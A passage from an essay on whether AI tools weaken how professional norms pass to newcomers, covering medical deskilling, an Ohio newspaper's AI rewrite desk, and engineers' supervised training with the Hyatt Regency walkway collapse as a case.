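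Most of these specialists work where AI is still rare in their field, so their answers are predictions. Marchi and Corbetta acknowledge that they collected perceptions and no data on competence. They invited 150 experts through professional networks, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. A US survey reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* found similar worry among 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses.

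The Polish study probably accounts for some of this fear, and it has gained authority as other writers repeat it. Marchi and Corbetta call it the first prospective demonstration that AI causes deskilling in a clinical setting. But the study was retrospective, meaning that the researchers used records of examinations already done, and Budzyń and colleagues said only that AI "might" reduce detection.

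### The argument about moral judgment

Writers on medicine took the idea of moral deskilling from Vallor's argument about soldiers. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, propose two ways it might happen to doctors. Doctors who focus on interpreting the software's results may give patients less attention, and so get worse at taking a history and breaking bad news kindly. Those who leave decisions to the system may stop noticing when its advice conflicts with what a patient needs or values.

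Suppose a frail 84-year-old woman has told the nurse that she never wants another colonoscopy. The software marks three tiny polyps, the doctor removes them, and the clinic's system recommends another examination in a few years. A doctor who had talked with her would know to ask whether she wants any follow-up, but a doctor who just follows each recommendation may never realize they should ask. Trainees who work this way from the start may not learn to ask patients what they want.

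Deference is the best-supported part of this account. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained to use AI. Evidence from colonoscopy hints at the same thing. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors using the software remove between 11% and 39% more polyps that turn out to have no potential for cancer. Some of that is caution, since it is hard to judge a polyp by eye. But a doctor may also find it easier to remove a polyp the software has marked than to explain later why they left it. These findings show doctors deferring to software on matters of fact, but nobody tested whether they would also defer to it on what a patient ought to want.

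The medical literature contains arguments that doctors lose moral judgment, but no measurements of such a loss. El Tarhouny and Farghaly's opinion piece bases its passage on moral deskilling on a 2021 conceptual analysis by the philosopher Leslye Dias Duran. Natali and colleagues, including Dias Duran, searched systematically for work on AI and deskilling in medicine and selected 22 papers. Six reported interviews about people's views of AI, and the other sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

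### Becoming a doctor among machines

Medical educators also worry about professional identity, a trainee's sense of being a doctor with a doctor's duties. Ahmed and Khayal (2026) found it to be a recurring theme in the 34 sources they reviewed for *Regulation and Ethical Frameworks for AI in Health Professions Education*. They describe an old ideal of the physician as someone who knows things and can defend them, which is hard to live up to when a model produces a diagnosis without an explanation. They also ask whether software that watches students during exams damages the trust on which identity depends. They propose that qualified teachers keep the final say over students' progress, but they present this as a guide for research, not a tested result.

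AI may change the relationship between senior and junior doctors more than it changes either of them. El Tarhouny and Farghaly point out that trainees often know the new tools better than the doctors supervising them. Polanyi's apprentice learned by trusting a master, but a consultant who is new to the software is a weaker model, at least for that part of the job. Residents could still learn from a senior who openly doubts the software's answer and checks it, but a senior who accepts the answer because the clinic is running late will teach them to do the same.

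Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, raises a problem that would remain even if doctors kept all their skills. Medicine increasingly sorts people by molecular markers and predicted risk, so a doctor trained to recognize diseases may face a patient who has a high risk score but no disease. Germenis argues that this changes what doctors can responsibly know and tell patients. Professional norms may therefore be inadequate even when they are passed on perfectly. A resident can learn from a good senior doctor how to tell someone that they have cancer, and still have no example to follow when telling a patient about a probability calculated by a program.

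### What happens to the time saved

The opposing argument is that AI could give doctors more contact with patients, which moral deskilling is supposed to reduce. Software can now listen to a consultation and write the notes. Oettl and colleagues describe a randomized trial of two such programs among 238 doctors in 14 specialties. Users of one, Nabla, spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without a program, while users of the other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, saved no significant time. Users of both programs scored better on measures of burnout, which may affect their conduct, since exhausted people tend to be less patient. As Oettl and colleagues report it, the trial did not show that doctors spent the saved time with patients.

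Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, gave a reason to expect that doctors won't spend the time AI saves them listening to patients. Demand for healthcare is nearly unlimited, and a hospital can count the patients it treats far more easily than it can measure how well anyone listened to them, so managers may use the saved time to book more appointments. Sparrow and Hatherley wrote before note-taking software was common, but their point about incentives still holds. It also applies to teaching, since a senior doctor who saves an hour on paperwork will spend it with residents only if the hospital allows it.

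Novices also write notes, and a resident who writes up a consultation has to decide what the patient meant and admit what they forgot to ask. Software may remove some of that practice, but the resident faces another test of honesty when deciding whether to sign a note they have not read. A supervisor could learn a good deal about a trainee by occasionally asking what was in a note they signed.

None of these studies or reviews measured trainees' ethical conduct, empathy or reporting of errors after working with AI. The closest data on conduct come from the Norwegian study, where doctors took slightly longer to withdraw the camera while the AI was on, so there is no sign that the software made them hurry. These times are rough because the register rounds them to the minute and many examinations had to be left out. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give residents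 a case in which the software's advice contradicts a wish recorded in the patient's notes, and see who notices. They could also score how well residents disclose an error, and compare those trained with and without AI.

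## Newsrooms: reporters who no longer write the story

Some reporters at an Ohio newspaper gather the facts for stories that an AI model writes, much as a resident may examine a patient and then sign a note that software wrote. Journalism is a good test of the transmission argument because newcomers have few places outside the newsroom to learn its norms. American reporters need no license, and no board can bar them from the profession for a false quotation, so most learned what colleagues expected on the job. Two classic accounts of newsrooms in the 1950s and early 1960s describe how that happened, and in both, beginners picked up bad conduct along with good.

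### Learning the paper's line

For *Social Control in the Newsroom* (1955), the sociologist Warren Breed, who had worked on newspapers himself, interviewed some 120 journalists, mostly in the northeastern United States, on papers that sold between 10,000 and 100,000 copies a day. The sample was not random, and he called the study exploratory. He wanted to know why reporters followed their publisher's policy, meaning the paper's consistent slant on subjects such as politics, business and labor. Papers served a policy by leaving things out, burying an awkward story on an inside page or giving a friendly one more room than it deserved, and almost never by lying. Slanting the news this way broke journalism's norms of impartiality and fair play, so no publisher wanted to be caught ordering it.

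Nobody told new reporters what the policy was. None of the papers had a training program, and reporters said they learned "by osmosis." They read their own paper, wrote stories like the ones in it, and noticed which sentences the editor struck out. One reporter kept covering a union that was about to strike until the boss remarked on it, then took the hint and wrote less. Another wrote a series on resort hotels that discriminated against Jews, and it never appeared. A third heard his publisher's alarm on election night in 1948, when the Democrats appeared to have won both houses of Congress.

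Breed gave six reasons why reporters conformed even when they disagreed:

1. Editors could punish them, though they seldom did. One editor had fired two people in 12 years.
2. They felt grateful to the older hands who had taught them and stood up for them.
3. They wanted promotion.
4. No rival group pulled them the other way. The union kept out of such matters.
5. They enjoyed the work and the company.
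6. They cared so much about getting news that they stopped asking whether it was slanted.

Readers hardly appear in this list, because a reporter's rewards came from colleagues and bosses. The second reason, respect for seniors, varied most from paper to paper, and Breed thought it the most important. Where reporters respected their seniors, the paper did a good conventional job of gathering news and had little trouble over policy. Where they did not, they covered their beats carelessly and were sometimes hostile to the policy too. Diligence and obedience to policy both came from this respect, so a newsroom could not easily have had diligent reporters who did not follow its policy.

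Breed's figures suggest that years in a newsroom weakened some journalists' convictions. Of the 46 staff under 35, 34 held more liberal views than their publisher's policy, compared with only 8 of the 26 older ones. He supposed that the older men had "mellowed." But the difference may be a selection effect, since he also observed that the most determined dissenters could leave the business. He did not study where reporters had learned their ethical norms, though he mentions newcomers arriving "fresh from the ideals of college." His evidence suggests that apprenticeship taught reporters their paper's slant, and that their ethics had to withstand it.

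### Invented quotes and a stolen bicycle

In *Writing News and Telling Stories* (1975), the historian Robert Darnton recalled working for the Newark Star-Ledger and The New York Times between 1959 and 1964. He thought that most reporters, including many with journalism degrees, learned to write news through an apprenticeship. Copy boys carried pages from the reporters' typewriters to the editors, and by watching and listening they absorbed the craft's ethos, which included accuracy, speed and keeping calm. This is one man's memory, and he admitted that he never got past the beginner's stage.

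The strongest taboo was against "piping," which meant distorting a story to fit an editor's idea of it. An assistant city editor at the Times once got the idea for a pollution story when his son complained that an ice-cream cone had become so dirty on the street that he had to throw it away. The reporter built the story around the boy and embellished it by adding that he missed the trash can. The editor was delighted, but her reputation among the other reporters plummeted, and Darnton thought this deterred others from piping.

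Darnton learned other things at Newark's police headquarters, where he started. Every hour or so he fetched the police reports and read them aloud to the older reporters, who were playing poker and told him which ones were stories. When he took what looked like a spectacular crime to the homicide squad, a detective pointed out that the people in it were black, so it was not a story. When they needed a quote from a grieving parent, he and some of the others made one up, since they knew what a bereaved mother was expected to say.

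For practice, Darnton once wrote four plain paragraphs about a boy who had been robbed of his bicycle. To show him how it should be done, a veteran typed out a new version in about a minute, inventing a piggy bank, a shiny red Schwinn and a consoling father. Darnton then telephoned the real father and asked about an allowance, a piggy bank and the color of the bicycle until he had enough details to fit the veteran's version. The story ran on the front page with his first byline, and the neighbors collected money for a new bicycle. In one afternoon the veteran had taught him that details should come from a source, and also that a reporter could decide beforehand what the source would supply.

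### How the Cleveland desk works

The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, and its website Cleveland.com have gone further than most papers in taking the writing away from reporters. According to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human* (2026), the newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. Its editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025, and by mid-January Joshua Newman was working on stories with AI. The rewrite desk mostly handles short, simple stories from Lorain, Lake and Geauga counties, which the paper had covered much less since closing most of its outlying bureaus over a decade ago.

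The reporter gathers the information and types up the notes and quotes. Newman gives them to a version of ChatGPT that the paper's owner, Advance Local, runs in-house, and prompts it to write a full draft. He checks the draft and sends it back to the reporter, who can change it and has the final say. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, sent in notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers and got back a draft that became a 600-word article. She told the Post that she still outlines her stories: "I still decide what the news is and what the tone should be." Other stories need much less from the reporter, and some only rewrite a press release.

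The model is most likely to make mistakes in quotes, Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told the Columbia Journalism Review for *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Newman and the reporter both check for this, and Atassi said in February that no such error had reached publication. A Cleveland reporter who lets a garbled quote through may not know it is wrong, unlike the Newark reporters who invented a mother's grief. Preventing false quotes therefore now depends more on checking the draft against the source material and less on resisting the temptation to invent. Experienced journalists can also miss false quotes. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotes that AI had fabricated, according to The Objective's *It's healthy for student journalists to raise concerns about AI* (2026).

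Accounts of how much work the reporters do are hard to reconcile. Quinn says the desk has given each reporter the equivalent of an extra workday a week, which they spend meeting people. Atassi told the Columbia Journalism Review that they were producing the same number of stories as before, but Quinn told the Post that he expected the reporters on the three county beats to file four stories a day. Both may be true if the county reporters produce far more than the rest of the newsroom. Four stories in an eight-hour day leaves two hours for each, including making calls, taking notes and checking the draft, which puts reporters under some pressure to skim. The paper's history also gives reason to doubt that the desk saves time, because an earlier set of AI tools turned up so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

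Readers cannot always tell how a story was written. A reporter who does little more than forward a document shares the byline with the "Advance Local Express Desk." A reporter who supplied real notes gets the byline alone, although the AI wrote the draft. Quinn compared not disclosing the AI's role to not disclosing the use of Microsoft Excel. But unlike using a spreadsheet, writing a draft involves choosing which fact goes first. Darnton's colleagues considered the choice of the first sentence so much a part of being a professional that they took offense when an editor changed it.

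### The applicant who withdrew

On February 14, 2026, Quinn published a column about a recent graduate who withdrew from a reporting fellowship after learning that it involved no writing. "Artificial intelligence is not bad for newsrooms. It's the future of them," he wrote. He blamed journalism schools for teaching students to fear AI. *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes his advice to skip the journalism degree and study subjects such as political science, with communications law and ethics as electives.

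Quinn's case is stronger than the outrage suggested. Few people were doing the county work before, so the desk did not take most of it from novices. Reporters who are out talking to people may also learn things that reporters at a keyboard miss. Atassi's example is Drown, who sat at kitchen tables in Lorain County with families worried that the state was assembling farmland for industry. Breed found that reporters were free to start their own stories but seldom did, because they were overloaded with routine coverage. He thought such stories were among the best ways to get around a publisher's slant. One reporter in his study, on a paper just north of the Mason-Dixon line, kept proposing stories about race relations, and his boss printed them despite disagreeing with the idea. An extra day a week could give reporters time for more stories of their own.

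Several staff members disagreed, mostly speaking anonymously for fear of retribution. One told the Post that the tools risked turning the paper into a "content farm" and depriving younger journalists of on-the-job training. Another said the guardrails were minimal, which Quinn denied. A third had tried to use the tools and was then marked down in an annual review for not using AI enough. If Breed was right that newcomers adopt a newsroom's standards largely out of respect for their seniors, this resentment matters apart from any loss of practice. A young reporter who thinks the editor is cheapening the paper may learn less from that editor, including about why a quote has to be exact.

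The fellowship also shows how a change in tasks can change who applies. MacIntyre would say the applicant cared about a good that only writing could provide, and gave up the pay to keep it. If many such people stay away, the paper will hire more people who don't mind not writing, and its standards could shift before any training begins. That might not be a loss, since someone who loves interviewing and dislikes writing could be a scrupulous reporter. The Objective's author, who is early in her career, says most of the reporting jobs she sees ask for knowledge of AI tools, and she wonders whether she will have to choose between getting hired and criticizing the technology.

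In September, the desk put the wrong name on a story. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*, reported that the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, who covers government, had appeared on an item about a county official stepping down. Durbin was on her honeymoon and "did not write or review a word of it." The paper removed her name and added a correction. Quinn called it "a simple mistake" between two editors, according to *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (2026), a post on Dynamics of Writing, a journalism teacher's blog. It was probably an honest error, and it did not involve inexperienced staff. But readers used to be able to tell from a byline who had done the work, and a mix-up like this is much easier to make when no reporter has to have written the story.

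Reporters have begun to defend that norm together. Breed found no evidence that staff had ever "ganged up" against a publisher's policy. In October 2026, journalists at two other Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, withheld their bylines over an AI tool from their owner, USA TODAY Co., according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). Their union succeeded the one that Breed described as staying out of newsroom policy. Like the reporters who looked down on piping, they were enforcing a standard that management had not asked for. They had presumably learned it before the tool arrived, so the protest is weak evidence of whether people who start with the tool will feel the same way.

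### The older rewrite desk

Quinn's model has a precedent. Newspapers used to employ rewrite men, who took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into stories on deadline. In some of the pressrooms Darnton knew, one man did the legwork while the others played poker. He then dictated the facts to the group, and each reporter wrote his own version or phoned it in to a rewrite man at the office. Many stories therefore came from people who had not seen the events, and newspapers saw no conflict between this and training reporters.

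But rewrite was a job for skilled people. At the Times the rewrite men sat at the front of the room beside the star reporters, near the editors, and some reporters said they did not feel fully professional until they had spent a year on the night rewrite desk. Under the old division of labor, reporters learned to gather facts and to write stories at different points in their careers, while a Cleveland fellow who files notes would learn only to gather facts. The rewrite man was also a colleague on the phone who could ask a beginner how he knew that the driver was drunk. Newman can ask such questions, and the model could if someone told it to, so whether beginners get them depends on how busy the desk is.

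Quinn has suggested giving Newman's job to reporters straight out of college, so that they would learn what makes a good story. This would restore some of what the fellowship lacks. A graduate on the desk would see many reporters' notes, compare each draft with them and catch altered quotes. Graduates would also get unusual practice in candor, since they would sometimes have to tell an older reporter that the notes did not support the story. But the newspaper relies on the desk to catch the model's errors, and a beginner who has never covered a council meeting would have trouble noticing what the notes leave out. It would make sense to give graduates a spell on the desk after they had done some reporting, with an experienced editor checking the same drafts.

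### What drafting teaches and what reporting teaches

Suppose a new reporter covers a school board meeting about a leaking roof. The superintendent says the roof "could become" unsafe, a parent says it has made her son ill, and the reporter forgets to call the roofing contractor. A reporter who writes the story without AI has to choose between "could become unsafe" and "is unsafe," and has to make clear that the illness is the parent's claim. When the reporter gets to the contractor, the only truthful thing to write is that nobody called, so an honest beginner makes the call.

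An AI model might handle the first two points well. On the third, it might leave the contractor out or supply the stock line that the company did not respond to a request for comment. Like the night nurse's copied breathing rate, that line would be plausible but false. A reporter who reviews the draft carefully will catch it, but a missing call is harder to notice in a finished story than when it stops the reporter halfway through writing one. As a reader commented on Kennedy's post, when the writing will not work, the problem is usually in the reporting.

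Drafting therefore seems to teach reporters the norms of attributing claims, not overstating them, quoting exactly, and finding out what they don't know. It also teaches fair emphasis, because the writer has to decide which side of a dispute goes first. Under the Cleveland arrangement, the reporter can still make these decisions in the notes and the final review, as Drown evidently does. But a beginner who has never had to make them may not know that they are necessary.

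Reporting teaches norms for dealing with people, such as saying who you are, keeping a confidence, and listening to someone whose views you dislike. Darnton noticed that reporters with a regular beat wrote knowing they would have to face the same sources the next day. This encourages care, but also timidity. The veteran crime reporters in Newark drank and played cards with the police, adopted their view of crime, and never wrote about police brutality. Cleveland's reporters are supposed to spend their spare time asking mayors and police chiefs to coffee. They will get better stories that way, but they will also need an editor who notices when they start to see things as the chief does.

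The division of labor also affects the publisher's slant. Breed's reporters could soften a policy because they knew more than their editors and chose which facts to play up. A reporter who hands over notes still decides whom to interview and what to ask, but shares control of the emphasis with whoever writes the prompt. Beginners would also lose one way of learning the slant, which was seeing what the editor cut from their drafts. An editor could put the preference into the prompt without any reporter having to absorb it. That would make bias easier to impose, but it would leave the kind of written record that publishers in the 1950s deliberately avoided. Nobody has reported anything like this in Cleveland.

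Kennedy, who teaches at Northeastern University, thinks that handing over the writing is probably fine for a house fire or a court hearing, but not for deeper stories based on many interviews. That sounds right for readers, but it is backward for training, because beginners learned on the small stories. Breed's cub reporters spent their first months on minor accidents, meetings and the weather, where a mistake did little damage and an editor could correct it in a minute. Reporters who hand over every such story to the desk will have had no practice when they get their first complicated one.

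AI can also give beginners more responsible work. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) describes how interns and inexperienced journalists in Norwegian newsrooms used generative AI during the 2025 parliamentary election to develop quizzes that match voters with parties. Editors might not have given them the job without it. A quiz that can influence voters is a serious responsibility, and interns could learn a lot about fairness from making one if someone experienced goes through the questions with them. The study warns, however, that relying on AI for such work could erode skills across the newsroom until nobody could check the systems properly. It measured neither outcome and could not determine whether AI had influenced the coverage.

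### A new ladder

Lowe (2026), in *Journalism will rebuild the apprenticeship ladder*, made the most recent proposal for training beginners, on December 3. Mira Lowe, dean of the journalism school at Florida A&M University, came up through newsrooms and lists the dull jobs that used to teach the trade, such as sitting through public meetings, transcribing interviews and confirming quotes. Searching old clippings before an interview taught her to spot contradictions and ask better questions. AI can now do that search in seconds, and she does not want to bring the drudgery back. She asks newsrooms to deliberately give young reporters the time in their communities, experienced people to learn from and room to make mistakes that the drudgery used to provide by accident.

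The proposal correctly identifies older journalists' attention as the scarce resource. It does not specify what the rungs of the ladder would be or who would pay for them, and it rests on her experience, without comparing reporters trained in different ways. A modest version would fit easily into the Cleveland system. New reporters could write one of their four daily stories themselves, and an editor could go through it with them alongside an AI version written from the same notes. The comparison would show them where they, and sometimes the AI, had overstated something.

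Some journalism teachers already do something similar. Poynter (2026) describes a class exercise in which students checked an AI outline of a story for missing points and wrong emphasis, and considered whether they could have organized it better themselves. They also discussed whether Quinn's policy was ethical. Kennedy and his colleagues let students use AI for research but generally forbid it for drafting, because they consider learning to write one of the main reasons to be there. Classrooms can give people practice in drafting, but mistakes matter less there because no parent or contractor calls the next morning to complain.

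The hidden curriculum also affects students before they have jobs. A'lauren Gilchrist, who edits a student newspaper, told The Objective that seeing experienced journalists use ChatGPT makes it seem more acceptable to students. After one of Gilchrist's writers submitted a draft that came entirely from ChatGPT, the paper's adviser taught the student editors a professional norm, talking with them at length about checking that drafts were the writers' own work.

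Employers increasingly expect graduates to arrive with such norms. The National Council for the Training of Journalists, Britain's main training body, talked to 14 news organizations, all of which used AI to some extent. Granger (2026) reports in *NCTJ* that they want recruits with a stronger grasp of AI and ethics, and that the council is reconsidering what it teaches. Many newsrooms offer little training of their own. Press Gazette's *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms* covers an industry survey in which 61% of newsrooms offered staff no formal training in new skills. The Reuters Institute found that 32% of British journalists said their main outlet provided training on AI, while 44% said it had rules or guidelines on human oversight. Breed's papers had no training programs either, but their beginners could copy the older reporters around them.

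Beginners report feeling unprepared, mostly in technical skills. Tickaroo, which sells software for live reporting, surveyed 172 British students and early-career journalists. They rated their confidence in AI and automation at 2 out of 5, the lowest score for any skill, according to *3 gaps early career journalists see in today's media industry*. *What do emerging journalists (really) think of the news industry?* (2025) adds that their training had prepared them fairly well in traditional skills. In another survey, reported in Journalism UK's *Shaping the future of journalism*, 74% of students and new professionals expected AI to affect the industry significantly, but only about half thought it threatened journalists. These surveys measure confidence and expectations. A more useful study would give young reporters a set of notes and an AI draft containing an altered quote, then record how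 many caught it and what they did next.

Any new way of training reporters would need editors with time to teach, and local papers have few. When an Axios reporter challenged Quinn in April about undisclosed AI-made videos, he replied, "we don't have resources to do it any other way," according to Poynter. According to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026), the newspaper chain has told employees that the local journalism it long relied on is no longer a viable business, and it plans to rebuild around AI. Cub reporters used to write up accidents and the weather in exchange for coaching, much as Rayo's junior lawyers did paperwork. The Cleveland reporters now supply notes instead. Their employer has a clear reason to keep them in the field, but much less reason to have a senior editor go over a paragraph with them.

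## Engineering: supervised years, and software without them

In the United States, engineers need a license to take responsibility for work on bridges, buildings and water systems, and to get one they must first spend years working under a licensed engineer. Most programmers, including many whose software runs in banks and hospitals, don't need a license or a period of supervised work. They learn much of what colleagues expect when other programmers review their code.

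AI can now do much of the beginner's work in both licensed engineering and software. In engineering, the evidence about what might follow consists of rules, ethics opinions and one notorious disaster. Software has a randomized experiment, but it measured skill rather than conduct.

### Four years before the seal

In Wisconsin, an applicant with a four-year engineering degree needs at least four years of experience showing that they are fit to be put in charge of engineering work. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires that they gain this experience under a registered professional engineer and that it show "progressive development of competence", so four years of repeating the same task would presumably not qualify. Another state's rules, as reproduced by Slippery Rock University, ask for either two years of experience in charge of work or a four-year mentoring program.

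At least one regulator also sets conditions on remote supervision. Companies in Alabama that want to supervise trainee engineers remotely must write a training plan that sets out how often trainee and supervisor will meet in person, according to the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *The Standard* (2025). The plan must also lead the trainee toward greater knowledge and responsibility.

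A licensed engineer may put a personal seal on drawings only after being in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active involvement from conception to completion, in a passage that its ethics board quotes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The engineer must make the decisions personally or direct the people who make them. Reviewing the finished drawings is not enough, because they don't show the load that somebody forgot or the safer design that somebody rejected. Like the nurse who copies forward a breathing rate, an engineer who seals work they did not direct vouches for care they never took, even if the drawing is correct.

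### The connection nobody checked

On July 17, 1981, guests at a dance in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City were standing and dancing on walkways hung from the atrium roof. The fourth-floor walkway fell onto the second-floor walkway below it, and both crashed onto the crowd. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200, according to Texas A&M University's teaching case *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017).

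The engineers had designed long steel rods that ran from the roof, through the fourth-floor walkway, down to the second. Each walkway rested on its own nuts on those rods. Havens, the steel fabricator, did not want to thread the whole rod, so it replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One hung the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other hung the second-floor walkway from the fourth. The rods from the roof carried the same load as before, but the nuts under the fourth-floor walkway now carried twice as much, because they held up both walkways.

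Federal investigators calculated that the design load on each fourth-floor connection rose from 20,300 pounds to 40,700. In tests, connections of this kind failed at about 20,500 pounds on average. The city's building code required at least 33,900 pounds even for the original design, which had only about 60% of the required strength. The altered connection needed about 68,000 pounds and had roughly 30% of that. The walkways presumably lasted a year because they had never carried close to their full load.

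Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day. Rechtien (2014) bases the account in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* on the court's opinion. Duncan approved the change and recommended it to the architect without doing what he later admitted was necessary to confirm it was safe. In February 1979 the firm received 42 of Havens's detailed drawings, including the changed connection, and ten days later it returned them with Gillum's review stamp. Neither man had reviewed them. A technician had checked sizes and materials, but the firm's policy called for a detailed check of connections like these.

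Each side seems to have thought the other had designed the connection. Duncan testified that he meant Havens to design it, but his drawings did not give the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed the connection was already designed. Havens said it had phoned the firm to get the change approved, and the firm denied receiving the call. The engineers had another chance to catch the problem in October 1979, when part of the atrium roof fell during construction. Gillum's firm promised to check every steel connection, not just those in the roof, and then assured the owner that the whole atrium was safe. The owner was also partly to blame, because it had declined three requests from the firm to pay for an on-site inspector.

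In 1984 Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint, and in November 1985 an administrative commission found Gillum, Duncan and their firm grossly negligent. All three lost their Missouri licenses, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. The judges treated Gillum's insistence that the connection had not been his responsibility as a separate breach of professional duty. Like Bosk's surgeons, they were harsher on someone who would not answer for a mistake than they might have been on the mistake alone. Gillum and Duncan both went on to practice in other states.

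Supervised training did not prevent any of this. Gillum had held his Missouri license since 1968, and Duncan worked under his direct supervision. Duncan received his own Missouri license on February 27, 1979, the day after the stamped drawings went back to Havens. He may already have held one elsewhere, but on paper this was close to the arrangement recommended in the transmission argument, with a less experienced engineer doing real work under a senior one. We can't tell from one disaster how many other walkways stayed up because a well-trained engineer checked them. But it shows that the public can learn very little from a supervisor's name on the drawings about how much supervision took place.

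Gillum's defense also suggests that apprenticeship can pass on bad norms. He argued that usual engineering practice allowed him to rely on the fabricator to design the connections. The court ruled that Missouri's statute made the engineer responsible, whatever the custom. If he described the custom correctly, young engineers in many offices were learning from respected seniors to leave connections to someone else, and learning this well put the public at greater risk. The correction came from outside those offices, when the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a report after the collapse giving structural engineers full responsibility for their projects.

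### A promise and a ring

Canadian engineers responded to an earlier disaster with a ceremony. The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 76 people, according to the Corporation of the Seven Wardens' *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*. Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer and professor in Toronto, wanted graduates to commit to high standards and feel that they belonged to a profession. He wrote to Rudyard Kipling, who supplied the words for the ceremony and described the ring each new engineer would wear. Six engineers first took the Obligation in Montreal in April 1925, and more than half a million people have taken it since.

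The ring goes on the little finger of the working hand and has a rough surface, which Kipling likened to the unpolished character of young engineers. In the Obligation, graduates promise not to pass bad workmanship or faulty material, and they ask the senior engineers present to pardon their inevitable failures in advance. Bosk's surgeons used scolding to teach a similar lesson, that beginners will make mistakes but must not let bad work through.

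The ceremony comes at graduation, before the supervised years, and doesn't teach technical skills such as checking a steel connection. It is meant to instill a disposition to act well when nobody is looking. The ring, worn on the signing hand, might help by reminding engineers of their promise when they sign a drawing. It is hard to know whether it does, because taking part is optional. Engineers who wear the ring may have been more conscientious to begin with, which would bias a comparison of disciplinary records.

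In 2022 Engineers Canada backed a campaign by engineers, students and some of the ceremony's wardens to "retool" the ritual to fit contemporary values. The organizers' review committee then reported that it was not fully serving its purpose for a significant share of those who took part. The revised ceremony, introduced in 2025, keeps the ring and the Obligation and explains the history and values behind them. Its new English poem, which replaces one of Kipling's, is by Gisela Hippolt-Squair, an employee of the Alberta engineering body APEGA (2024). Apprenticeship rarely gets this kind of revision. The ceremony has a text, so a committee could read it, object to parts of it and vote on a better one, but nobody ever voted on the custom of leaving connections to the fabricator.

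### Engineer A loses a mentor

NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) lists a new opinion about AI from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, Case 24-2. In the case, Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, is technically strong but unsure about writing. Engineer B, a mentor and supervisor who used to review the drafts, has retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for infrastructure changes at the same site, and Engineer A uses AI to write the first draft of both. AI takes the senior engineer's place here, rather than the novice's as in most of the other cases.

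Engineer A checks the report carefully, comparing its facts with journal articles, but gives the plans only a quick look. The client finds the report's introduction so polished that the report seems to have two authors. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require.

The board found the work on the report partly ethical. Engineer A had reviewed the text as thoroughly as an intern's draft, but had put the client's private data into an open tool without permission and left out technical citations. The board did not object to using AI for the plans, but found that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without having been in responsible charge. It also decided that engineers have no general duty to tell clients they used AI unless a contract requires it, though earlier in the same opinion it had argued that the code's rule on giving credit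 warranted disclosure in this case.

Engineer A was trained, and the board accepted that Engineer A was competent. Engineer A felt weak at writing and checked the AI draft of the report properly, but skimmed the design, which was Engineer A's area of expertise. The scenario is written, so it is not evidence of how engineers behave, but the pattern is plausible. People tend to check what they distrust, and an experienced engineer has no reason to distrust a design that looks right.

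The board had already considered new tools in the 1990s, when it accepted that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided design under their direction and condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM that promised to let anyone design a highway by clicking on "Highways". For AI, it suggested that engineers treat the program like an intern: set the constraints beforehand, challenge its recommendations and accept only results they understand. This is sensible advice for protecting the client, but a human intern who is challenged by a senior engineer may remember it for forty years and become another Engineer B. The board wrote that AI cannot replicate mentorship, but it was not asked who should now mentor Engineer A or whether Engineer A should be training anyone.

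### When a program does the calculations

State boards have begun to spell out what responsible charge means in such cases. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool its rules do not ban. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) approved much more demanding guidelines in July 2025. Under them, engineers must be able to reproduce an AI program's output without AI. They should use AI only for kinds of work that their education and experience have already made them competent to do. They must also keep records of inputs and outputs.

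Suppose a junior used to spend two weeks calculating the loads on 200 steel connections, and a senior then went through ten of them and asked how the junior had got the answers. A program now does all 200 in a few minutes. To meet North Carolina's requirements, the senior would have to choose or verify the loads, follow the method and be able to redo any result by hand, which a senior who did such calculations as a junior can do.

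The public might well be safer with software checking connections. Checking every connection is dull and expensive, which is one reason Gillum's firm left it to a technician. A program given the revised drawing would have had a good chance of detecting that one walkway now hung from another. But the Hyatt connection failed partly because two firms each relied on the other to have designed it, and a program would be one more thing for everyone to rely on.

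Training the next generation of senior engineers is the harder problem. Read strictly, North Carolina's guidelines protect novice work without mentioning it, since engineers who must be able to reproduce a calculation have to learn how to do it. But the guidelines bind license holders, not trainees. A trainee could spend four years passing a program's results to a supervisor, and a licensing board would then have to decide whether that was progressive development of competence. If boards said no, firms would need to pay juniors for calculations the firms do not need, the same difficulty Rayo described for law firms. The juniors would also know that these calculations were exercises, whereas calculating a connection that will hold up a real floor gives an engineer some practice in worrying about the people on it.

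One compromise would be for the junior to calculate the few most dangerous connections by hand before seeing the program's answers, and for the senior to ask about every disagreement. This would take days rather than weeks, and it would keep a human calculation where an error could kill people. It would also give the junior an occasional chance to find and report the program's mistakes.

### What a code review teaches

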